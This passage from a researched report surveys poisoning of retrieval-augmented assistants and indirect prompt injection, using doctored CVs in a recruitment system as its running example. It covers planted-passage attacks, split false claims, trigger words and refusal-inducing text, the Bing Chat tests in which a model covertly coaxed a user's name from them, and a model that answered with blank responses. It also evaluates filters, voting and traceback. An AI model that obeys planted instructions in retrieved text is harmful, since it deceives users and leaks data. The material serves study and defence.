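The paper states several serious limits. It counts a retrieval hit whenever any of the 100 planted documents appears, even one written for a different question. The Natural Questions index was also tiny, with at most 127 genuine passages next to the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. The MS MARCO index held 9,139 genuine passages, and a planted document appeared for only 66% of questions. The attack succeeded for 61% to 63% of all questions on MS MARCO, so most of its failures there probably happened because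 no planted document was retrieved.

Each figure comes from a single run, the different attacks may have faced different questions, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B in the main test, but 71% in a separate comparison of retrievers with nominally the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than any of its leads over the second-best attack, which is a reason to be cautious about those leads.

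Rates vary even more between studies. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.8% for the template version of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, while *ToxicRAG* reports 47% for the same attack, questions and model. The two teams used different retrievers and collections. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking headline success rates from different papers because attackers' budgets, targets and assumptions differ.

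An attacker can also split a false claim between two passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one passage saying that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games and another saying that the winner of those games also won the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage states that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model given both may infer it. In a CV, one hidden passage could say that the payroll lead at a certain firm managed fourteen people, and another that the applicant held that post.

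The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and its success rate stayed high when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones four to one. Larger models, which are usually better at combining facts, were more vulnerable. The method suits an attacker who expects a filter to check passages one at a time. Unlike a single-document attack, it works only if the search returns both halves.

### Slanted opinions, refusals and trigger words

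Many questions that recruiters ask have no single correct answer. If a recruiter asks which applicant would be the best manager, a planted passage can tilt the reply without stating anything false, for instance by praising a leadership style that matches one applicant's. Fact-checking would catch little, because every sentence in the passage could be true. Topic-FlipRAG, one of the opinion attacks that Xu and colleagues survey, tries to shift the stance of answers across a whole topic, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions. It scored 0.49 with Qwen2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1 on a collection of controversial issues. These scores describe a shift across many answers, not the share of answers that changed sides.

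Other planted passages, once retrieved, make the model refuse to answer a legitimate question. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG. An applicant could use this against a rival by planting text that is retrieved when a recruiter asks about the rival. The recruiter would probably attribute the refusal to a gap in the files or an overcautious model, and might move on to the next candidate. Researchers have studied refusal attacks less than attacks that produce false answers, and evaluations mostly include them as one task in a broader set.

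Some planted passages are retrieved only when a question contains a trigger word chosen by the attacker. The attacker tunes the passage so that its embedding is close to the embeddings of questions that contain the word and far from those of other questions. Phantom and AgentPoison, two attacks of this type, plant text that produces harmful or biased output when the trigger appears.

Planted text is hard to keep dormant, as Thornton's experiments show. He used pairs of documents, one carrying the harmful content and the other helping to connect it to ordinary subjects. Both had to appear for the target question and stay out of the results for at least 70% of harmless ones. On a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks, but only three of the 50 also met the test for staying hidden. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the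 planted documents were retrieved in all 25 attacks but failed that test every time. They appeared for nearly every harmless question too, because little else in the sample used security vocabulary. Planted text is easiest to hide among documents on the same subject, which is where an applicant's false payroll claim would naturally be.

The trigger can be in text that the user copied rather than wrote. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, put it into instructional prompts, the ready-made templates that people take from websites and colleagues. The template works normally and reads naturally, but its wording steers the search towards the attacker's material. The attack succeeded up to 95.23% of the time, and the researchers designed it to keep working when users phrase their questions differently. A recruiter who pastes in such a template to compare CVs would supply the trigger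 without knowing it.

### What changes in a real system

In most of these experiments, the results of a single similarity search go straight to the language model. Companies often add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again. Reranking is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so it runs only on the passages the first search returns. A reranker can detect that a question pasted in front of a paragraph does not belong there, which a comparison of embeddings largely misses.

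Yang and colleagues tested two rerankers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. In the table, "plain false claim" means a planted passage with no added text to help the search find it.

| Attack | No reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4–4.6% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0–7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2–27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 31.6–34.8% |
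| Plain false claim | 37.0% | 27.6–30.2% |

The rerankers nearly eliminated the crude attacks but hardly affected plain false claims, which still worked more than a quarter of the time. With a reranker in place, most of the elaborate methods worked no better than these claims. A false claim in a CV reads like the text around it, so a reranker gives a recruitment system limited protection.

The protection also depended on how the team set up the rerankers. It trained them on genuine documents from the same field and added the target question to every candidate passage, so that planted passages gained no advantage by repeating it. A company that installs a standard reranker without these steps may get less protection. The researchers then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. It uses passages that answer the question directly in a confident, encyclopedic tone, and an attacker with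 access to the reranker can raise their rank by altering about 1% of the text. They report that this attack works well again, even with a single planted document.

Many systems also combine similarity search with keyword search, which ranks passages higher when they share the question's words. In Thornton's test on the security posts, adding keyword search cut the share of attacks in which both planted documents appeared from 38% to zero. When he tuned the documents for both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of the attacks succeeded. On the Wikipedia sample, the planted documents appeared every time, with or without keyword search. He worked alone with small samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

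Keyword search is probably weakest against the simplest attacks, because a passage that repeats the question contains all of its keywords. A CV that copies phrases from the job advertisement matches in the same way. Thornton's documents, by contrast, were tuned only for similarity, which doesn't ensure that they share words with the question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* acknowledges that it tested neither keyword search nor reranking, so its near-perfect retrieval rates apply only to systems that rely on embeddings alone.

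Competition from genuine passages also makes a large difference. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* measures it by the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which is 0.74 in the recruitment example. On MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Collections with millions of documents were as vulnerable as small ones. A question about spreadsheet skills is harder to target than one about an unusual payroll system, because hundreds of applicants mention spreadsheets. If the recruiter asks about the applicant by name, there is hardly any competition, because few documents besides the CV mention that person.

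Retrieving more passages brings in more genuine ones but doesn't eliminate the attack. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages (k) to 50 while planting only five, the false answer still appeared for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The next section covers a newer defence, in which software compares the retrieved passages with one another.

Finally, the attacker has to anticipate the question. Of the 64 attack studies Xu and colleagues reviewed, 33 assume a fixed target that the attacker knows in advance. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording, however. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Some assistants rewrite the user's question before searching, which disrupts simple attacks more. In the Enron mailbox, one type of planted email that repeated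 the user's question reached the top five results in 56% of trials with GPT-4o, while the version with a tuned string always did.

A job applicant can easily predict what a recruiter will ask about, because the job advertisement lists it. Misleading a general search assistant is much harder, since the attacker has to guess which of countless questions users will ask. In one real case in the hireEZ data, a CV copied the job's requirements in hidden text, so it was in effect written to match the recruiter's questions.

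## Detecting and outvoting planted passages

Once a search has returned passages from the doctored CV, the operator can still remove them before the model reads them or let genuine passages outvote them. After a wrong answer, the operator can also work out which passages caused it. Each defence relies on some difference between planted and genuine text, and an attacker who knows that difference can try to remove it.

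### Filtering by wording

The simplest filters measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and discard passages that score too high. This can catch the gibberish that some attacks produce when they tune text for a retriever, but fluent text gets through. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested such a filter on the passages that the PoisonedRAG team released for Natural Questions, and the filter missed all of them.

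TRIS, a filter by Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), combines three checks on the 50 passages that a search returns. The first check embeds the passages again with a different model from the retriever's, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second compares the question with the first 20 words or word fragments of each remaining passage and drops any passage that largely repeats the question. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage separately. TRIS drops passages that clearly contradict the model's answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update. By default, this slow check runs only when the other two disagree.

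The team tested 100 questions from each collection with GPT-3.5 Turbo and planted five passages per question:

| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy, no attack or defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

The check for repeated questions provided most of the protection, cutting attack success on Natural Questions to 4% by itself. It works because PoisonedRAG puts the question at the front of each planted passage. When the researchers paraphrased the question, nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50, and this check caught almost none of them. Attack success with paraphrased questions was 45% without a defence and 32% with the first two checks. Running the language-model check on every question lowered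 it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The team has not tested attackers who know which embedding model or thresholds TRIS uses.

The language-model check also works only if the model can answer the question from its training. On ten questions about events after that training, the check abstained every time and removed nothing. It would probably do the same for a question about an applicant's last job.

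Many other filters may also have done well because the planted passages repeated the question. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the exact question, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length. Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but the share missed by their re-implementation of the RAGuard filter rose from 19% to 76%.

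Some filters performed better. TrustRAG, which also uses clustering, still removed 98% of the planted passages when it had ten passages to compare, and 85% when it had five. In the ten-passage test, it also discarded 12% of the genuine passages. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages were discarded at the threshold they used, so it is hard to judge how much information a company would lose by using those filters.

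### Filtering by geometry

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for planted passages by measuring how each passage shifts the internal state of a second model, called a surrogate encoder. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage separately. Subtracting the first state from each of the others gives a list of numbers for each passage.

The software keeps the numbers that the passages change most, limits unusually large shifts, and subtracts the average shift to remove what all the passages share, which is mainly their topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts, because a few extreme values move it much less than they can move an average. It scores each passage by how far the direction of its shift differs from the median's and from those of its nearest neighbours. It then discards the outliers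 and keeps at most half of the retrieved passages.

The main test used 100 questions per collection, three small language models, and one planted passage among ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 38–40% to 3–6% on Natural Questions, from 51–61% to 6–11% on HotpotQA, and from 32–34% to 5–9% on MS MARCO. The loss of accuracy without an attack varied widely, although the paper calls it negligible. Mistral 7B lost nothing on MS MARCO, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% there and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

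Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted passage if two main conditions hold. Planted passages must make up less than half of the results, and their shifts must be far enough from those of the genuine passages. The operator cannot check the second condition on a live question without knowing which passages are planted. In the tests, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when up to two of the ten passages were planted. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

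The team also tested attackers who knew the whole method but could not use the surrogate encoder. Attack success rose only slightly, in one case from 8% to 11%. But the default encoder is a public model, so an attacker could guess it and tune passages against it. The paper leaves open how well the filter would resist an attacker who can query the encoder.

### Voting

Voting does not require anyone to recognise a planted passage. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the approach with a system called RobustRAG. Its keyword version works as follows:

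1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so a planted passage cannot add more than one vote to any word.
3. The software discards keywords with too few votes.
4. The model answers the question again using only the remaining keywords.

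Suppose a recruiter asks what job an applicant held at her last employer, and the search returns ten passages. Seven are genuine, from references and interviewers' notes, and list her as a payroll assistant. The other three are planted and list her as a payroll manager. A simple vote gives the genuine answer, seven to three. With six planted passages, only four genuine ones fit into the ten results, and the vote gives the false answer, six to four.

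The genuine answer can also lose when most of the passages are genuine. If only one of the seven genuine passages mentions the job, the other six produce "I don't know", and the planted claim wins by three votes to one. This is a serious weakness for a recruitment system, because an applicant's CV is often the only document that describes a past job.

The keyword version also depends on its threshold. In the paper's tests with short answers, a keyword needed votes from a fifth of the usable answers, or three votes if that was fewer. With ten usable answers, the threshold is two votes. One planted passage cannot supply enough votes, but three can, so "manager" would reach the final step alongside "assistant". An operator who expects three planted passages would need to require at least four votes, which would also discard facts that only two or three genuine passages mention.

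### What a certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no attack of a given size will succeed. In the simplest case, a vote between fixed options, they start with the genuine search results and assume that the attacker adds k′ passages. These push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The answer is certified if, among the genuine passages that remain:

votes for the top answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

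Each planted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, so k′ of them cannot close a gap larger than k′. With three planted passages out of ten, seven genuine ones remain. If all seven agree, the gap is seven and the answer is certified. If they split five to two, the gap is three and the attacker could force a tie. With six planted passages, only four genuine ones remain, so the gap is at most four and no answer can be certified. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, the gap is one, which is too small to certify the answer against even one planted passage.

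For the keyword version, software identifies which words would always pass the threshold, which never could, and which the attacker could push over it. It then generates an answer for every possible combination of keywords and records the worst one.

A certificate covers one question and one set of genuine search results. It guarantees that the answer stays correct as long as the search returns no more than k′ planted passages, whatever those passages contain, wherever they rank and however many more are in the store. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the document store and the question. Calculating a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of results known to be genuine, so a company can use certificates to test a system in advance but cannot certify the answer a recruiter has just received.

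The researchers tested 100 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, which covers recent news. They planted one passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, the keyword version cut the success rate of false statements from 80% to 15% with Mistral 7B and from 76% to 11% with Llama 2 7B. On Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 37–38% to 9–12%. Without an attack, the defended system was slightly more accurate on RealtimeQA than the undefended one, at 71% against 69% with Mistral.

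Certified accuracy, the share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer, was only 26% to 38% across these tests. The defence stopped most of the attacks the team tried, but for most questions a better attack might still work. With five of the ten passages planted, certified accuracy fell to zero.

Later studies found a larger loss of accuracy on questions without an attack. Quan and colleagues measured 55–57% accuracy for RobustRAG on HotpotQA, compared with 71–76% for the undefended system. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, and RobustRAG reads each passage separately. In tests with an attack, Bin Munir and colleagues measured 5% accuracy on HotpotQA for a simplified version of RobustRAG, then 53% in a smaller test with the same setting. They could not explain the gap.

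### Voting by contradiction

Reducing answers to keywords loses detail, particularly in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also generates a separate answer from each passage, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked passages to break ties. The language model then reads those passages in full.

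With GPT-4o mini and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG correctly answered 66% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset without an attack, about the same as an undefended system and more than RobustRAG's 60%. The researchers then replaced the top-ranked passage with one containing a planted instruction. Accuracy fell to 31% without a defence, 58% with RobustRAG and 60% with ReliabilityRAG. They report similar trends for planted false statements.

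ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. If at most a fifth of the results are planted and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks towards zero as the number of results grows. If the checker never made a mistake, the method would tolerate planted passages as long as they made up less than half of the results.

When two of ten retrieved results are planted, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 6% of the time. The checker the team used gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong, counting all types of error, so it may not meet this condition. Kumar and Sahaym found that their version of the contradiction check missed 94% of planted passages on Natural Questions and discarded 46% of genuine ones. But they planted five passages per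 question and retrieved ten, which is outside the range the guarantee covers.

Generating a separate answer for each passage is also slow. In the original tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. To save time, *PRA-RAG* (2026) works with embeddings instead. It retrieves a larger set of passages, selects a subset that agree, and combines their embeddings in a weighted average.

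### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a planted claim gets past these defences, a user may notice the wrong answer and report it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method for finding the texts responsible. It starts with the question and the wrong answer, and ranks every text in the store by similarity to the question.

Software gives the ranked texts to the language model in groups, five at a time in the tests, and checks whether each group leads the model to repeat the wrong answer. The search stops when only half of the groups tested have done so. If five planted texts fill the first group and the second group leads to a different answer, the search ends with ten suspect texts. It can also find planted texts that ranked just below the original results and would have replaced any the operator deleted.

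The software then scores each suspect on how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well its text helps a second language model predict the question, and how likely its text makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and divides the suspects into two clusters. It flags the cluster with the higher average.

The study tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, including three designed to evade it, and reports that it identified planted texts consistently and more accurately than the alternatives. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 86% to 98% of questions in these tests. Traceback cannot prevent the first wrong answer, and it leaves clean answers unchanged unless the operator deletes genuine texts by mistake. This can happen because the clustering step always flags something, even if the model made the error by itself. The method also relies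 on honest reports, so someone could try to get a genuine reference removed by reporting a correct answer as wrong.

An earlier method, RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses a language model to identify the planted texts among those retrieved. It repeats the search until none remain in the top results. Zhang and colleagues found that the method fails when the attacker disguises the link between the planted text and the wrong answer.

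*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for the attacker's answer before the system replies. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most increase the model's tendency to begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores common words and words from the question, and keeps phrases that recur across several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of those phrases as the model's output, and raises an alert if the same influential words keep recurring. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model could not run it.

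In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on a set of 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the same answer. Agreement between passages, which voting treats as a sign of truth, is a possible sign of an attack in TRACE. TRACE needs a phrase to recur in at least three or four passages, so a claim planted in only one would probably not trigger an alert.

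Most of these defences examine one question at a time, so they work better against an attack on a known question than against a campaign to slant a whole topic. Only two of the 56 defence studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed address attacks on unknown future questions or on large parts of a document store, although nearly half of the attack studies cover these cases. Traceback doesn't help much when planted text only slants the opinions in the assistant's answers, because no single answer is clearly wrong and a recruiter has no error to report.

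## Why models obey instructions found in retrieved text

Suppose the recruiter asks which applicants have run a payroll team, and the search returns the hidden instruction in the doctored CV without any filter removing it. The model may follow the applicant's instruction, even though the applicant has no authority over the assistant, because it arrives in the same form as the recruiter's question.

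The model processes everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An ordinary program keeps its own code separate from the files it opens, but a language model runs every token through the same calculations. Chat systems insert markers that label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Those markers are tokens too, and they affect the output only because the model learned in training to treat the labelled text differently.

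Training also explains why a model would follow instructions in a CV. Developers train chat models on many requests paired with good responses, and a request in a CV resembles those requests no matter who wrote it. Training the model to ignore every command in a document would make it less useful, because users often want it to follow such commands. For example, a recruiter might ask the assistant to rank applicants using the steps in a manager's email. The model has to infer from context which commands to follow, and the attacker wrote part of that context.

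### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper compares processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

The team tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They also built chat applications with simulated email, search and memory, which could not contact real systems. For Bing Chat, they used a browser feature that let the chatbot read the page the user had open. They put instructions in the HTML comments of pages on their own computers, so the public never came across them.

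In one test, Bing Chat received a hidden instruction to find out the user's real name. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their own name. The instruction was to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it included no topics or techniques. In other tests, Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and gave false summaries of search results.

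Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known prompt for bypassing its safety rules. The same kind of prompt worked when it came from a web page, because Microsoft's filter covered only the chat box. In most cases the planted instruction stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation. The attack on Copilot was less reliable. Comments planted in a software package changed Copilot's suggestions in small tests but had much less effect in larger programs.

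The paper uses transcripts to show that these attacks were possible, but it reports no success rates. Developers have since replaced all of the models it tested, but the newer ones still process commands and data as one sequence.

### The argument over a fix

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that uses SQL, a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL commands into a web form, and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

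*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. One of its examples is a recruitment system that scores a CV containing hidden text.

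The article's preferred comparison is to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Operators should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and should limit the damage they can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Willison (2025) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Agentic systems can take actions as well as answer questions.

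AI developers largely accept that they cannot guarantee safety. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers argue, however, that training can make models follow planted instructions much less often. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate realistic documents with planted instructions designed to obtain sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore those instructions and complete the user's original request. It reports that attacks succeeded much less often afterwards, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

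One of the attacks uses software that generates many planted instructions, tests them on the model, discards the failures and refines the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Training roughly halved the success rate, which is a real gain, but the newer model is still far from safe.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. David C asks whether anything guarantees that a planted command will fail, and nothing does. A parameterised query blocks inputs nobody has thought of yet, while a model's test score covers only the attacks someone tried. But an operator can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how often attacks will succeed. A low rate may be acceptable if a recruiter checks the result and a mistake wastes a few minutes. It is much harder to accept if the assistant can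 send applicants' files to an outside address without anyone's approval.

SQL injection also shows that a complete fix is not enough. David C notes that attackers were using SQL injection by the late 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but few had protected them. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way, but prompt injection has no complete fix that they could adopt later.

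### Defences inside and around the model

One defence, which Microsoft researchers call spotlighting, is to mark retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. Software can put a label before and after a retrieved CV, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text. The developer's instructions then tell the model never to follow commands in marked text. An applicant who guesses the label can fake the end of the marked section, so a mark that runs through the whole text is safer, especially if software picks a new one for each request. Encoding separates the text most clearly, but weaker models may misread it. According to David C, even putting retrieved text in simple XML tags can help.

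How well spotlighting works depends on how reliably the model follows the rule about marked text. Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to follow it. In StruQ, software puts the trusted instruction and the outside text in separate fields marked with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text so an attacker can't forge them. The developer then trains the model on examples in which the outside text contains a command and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign also separates the fields, but pairs each attack with two responses, one that answers the user and one that carries out the planted command. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A company that rents a closed model usually can't add this training itself and has to rely on the developer.

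Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents and tools comes last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the ones above it. This helps when a CV tells the assistant to disregard the recruiter's question, because the two clearly conflict, but it helps less when the planted instruction conflicts with nothing, such as a request to mention a particular certificate. The ranking also depends on how the operator's software builds the prompt. If the software pastes the CV into the same message as the recruiter's question, the model may rank the CV's text as highly as the user's.

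A separate detector can check retrieved text before the main model reads it, or check the model's answer afterwards. Operators can add or update a detector without retraining the main model. Google uses classifiers trained to recognise prompt injection as one of several layers of defence around Gemini. David C warns against detectors that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly. A detector based on a language model handles new wording better, but the text it examines can mislead it too. It may also flag harmless documents, such as a security specialist's CV that describes work on prompt injection.

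Developers of these defences often reported very low attack success rates. In late 2025, researchers tested a range of published defences against attackers who knew how each one worked and kept revising their attacks. Most of the defences did much worse than in their original evaluations, which had relied mainly on fixed sets of attacks. Google DeepMind had found the same problem earlier that year in tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). SecurityBrief UK reports that standard defences in those tests worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones.

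Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In one test, an attacking model proposes a planted instruction, receives a score from the target system and uses it to improve the next version. The attacker cannot see the user's conversation, so the instruction has to work across many different ones. An applicant receives no score from the company's assistant but can practise on a similar public model.

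All of these defences target commands, so a model that ignored every command in the doctored CV could still repeat the false payroll claim.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

AI companies now publish test results for prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most useful for comparing results across different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table, and Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported those for adaptive attacks in coding. The Decoder reported the results of a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

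| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
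| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 results in February 2026 and the Opus 5 results in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. If the benchmark had not changed, attacks on Mythos 5.1 would succeed less often than the 2.0% recorded for Opus 5. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That could help an attacker who plants text in the name of the head of recruitment, although a low score on the benchmark suggests that such tricks rarely work.

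*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, hundreds of times as often as direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. Indirect attacks probably succeed more often because they are inside material the model has to read to do its task.

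The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%. Even with a success rate of 0.1%, 100 attempts would give the attacker almost a 10% chance.

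Real attempts are rarely independent. Single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach about that level. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so an attack that failed once was likely to fail again. The formula can also underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure.

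A percentage also depends on what the testers counted. Fable 5's 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more robust. An operator comparing two models needs to check that their scores were calculated the same way.

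The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is an impressive result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low success rate. If they were a random sample of all similar scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A perfect score in one setting also may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment but failed most of the 200-attempt tests in the graphical interface. None of these tests used an assistant that reads CVs and a recruiter's mailbox.

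The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. An applicant with one CV gets an attempt only when a search returns the hidden instruction, while someone who emails the recruiter every day gets many more. A large recruiting platform also faces many attackers at once. If one CV in a thousand contains an explicit instruction, which the hireEZ data suggest is possible, a million CVs would contain about a thousand instructions. If a search returned each instruction once and the model followed 1% of them, about ten attacks would succeed. A company with a few hundred applicants might never see a successful attack unless somebody targeted it.

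Some of the safest models avoid attacks by giving no answer. The security company Reco ran 431 evaluations of Fable 5, some with poisoned content in a knowledge base, and found that its safety score was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what was suspicious and declined. A blank response protects the applicants' data, but the recruiter doesn't get an answer or learn which document caused the problem. An attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from discussing a rival would have succeeded.

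### A planted task that looks like ordinary work

Tests of prompt injection usually measure whether a model does something clearly outside the user's request, such as revealing a secret. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test of a less obvious kind of instruction. Howard's team made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also contained hidden text, including a sixth problem: solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

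The team gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. With the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly answering 3 and 8.

The hidden text also contained more suspicious requests for any AI system to identify its maker and version and to provide a cryptographic signature, along with a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these requests. Codex wrote on its answer sheet that it treated notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions", but it still included the sixth solution. The extra problem looked like every other problem on the quiz, so a rule against following suspicious commands did not cover it.

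Howard's team recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The assistants' behaviour was also partly reasonable, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed that the sixth problem was not on the visible page. A teacher reading the sheet could have crossed it out.

In a recruitment system, that kind of disclosure might never reach anyone. Hidden text in a CV could add a plausible selection criterion that favours the applicant, and the assistant could use it to compare candidates. If the software saved only the final ranking, the recruiter would not know that an applicant had helped to set the criteria. A detector trained on hostile commands would probably miss the added criterion, but comparing the visible page with the extracted text could still expose it.

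## How an obeyed instruction leaks records

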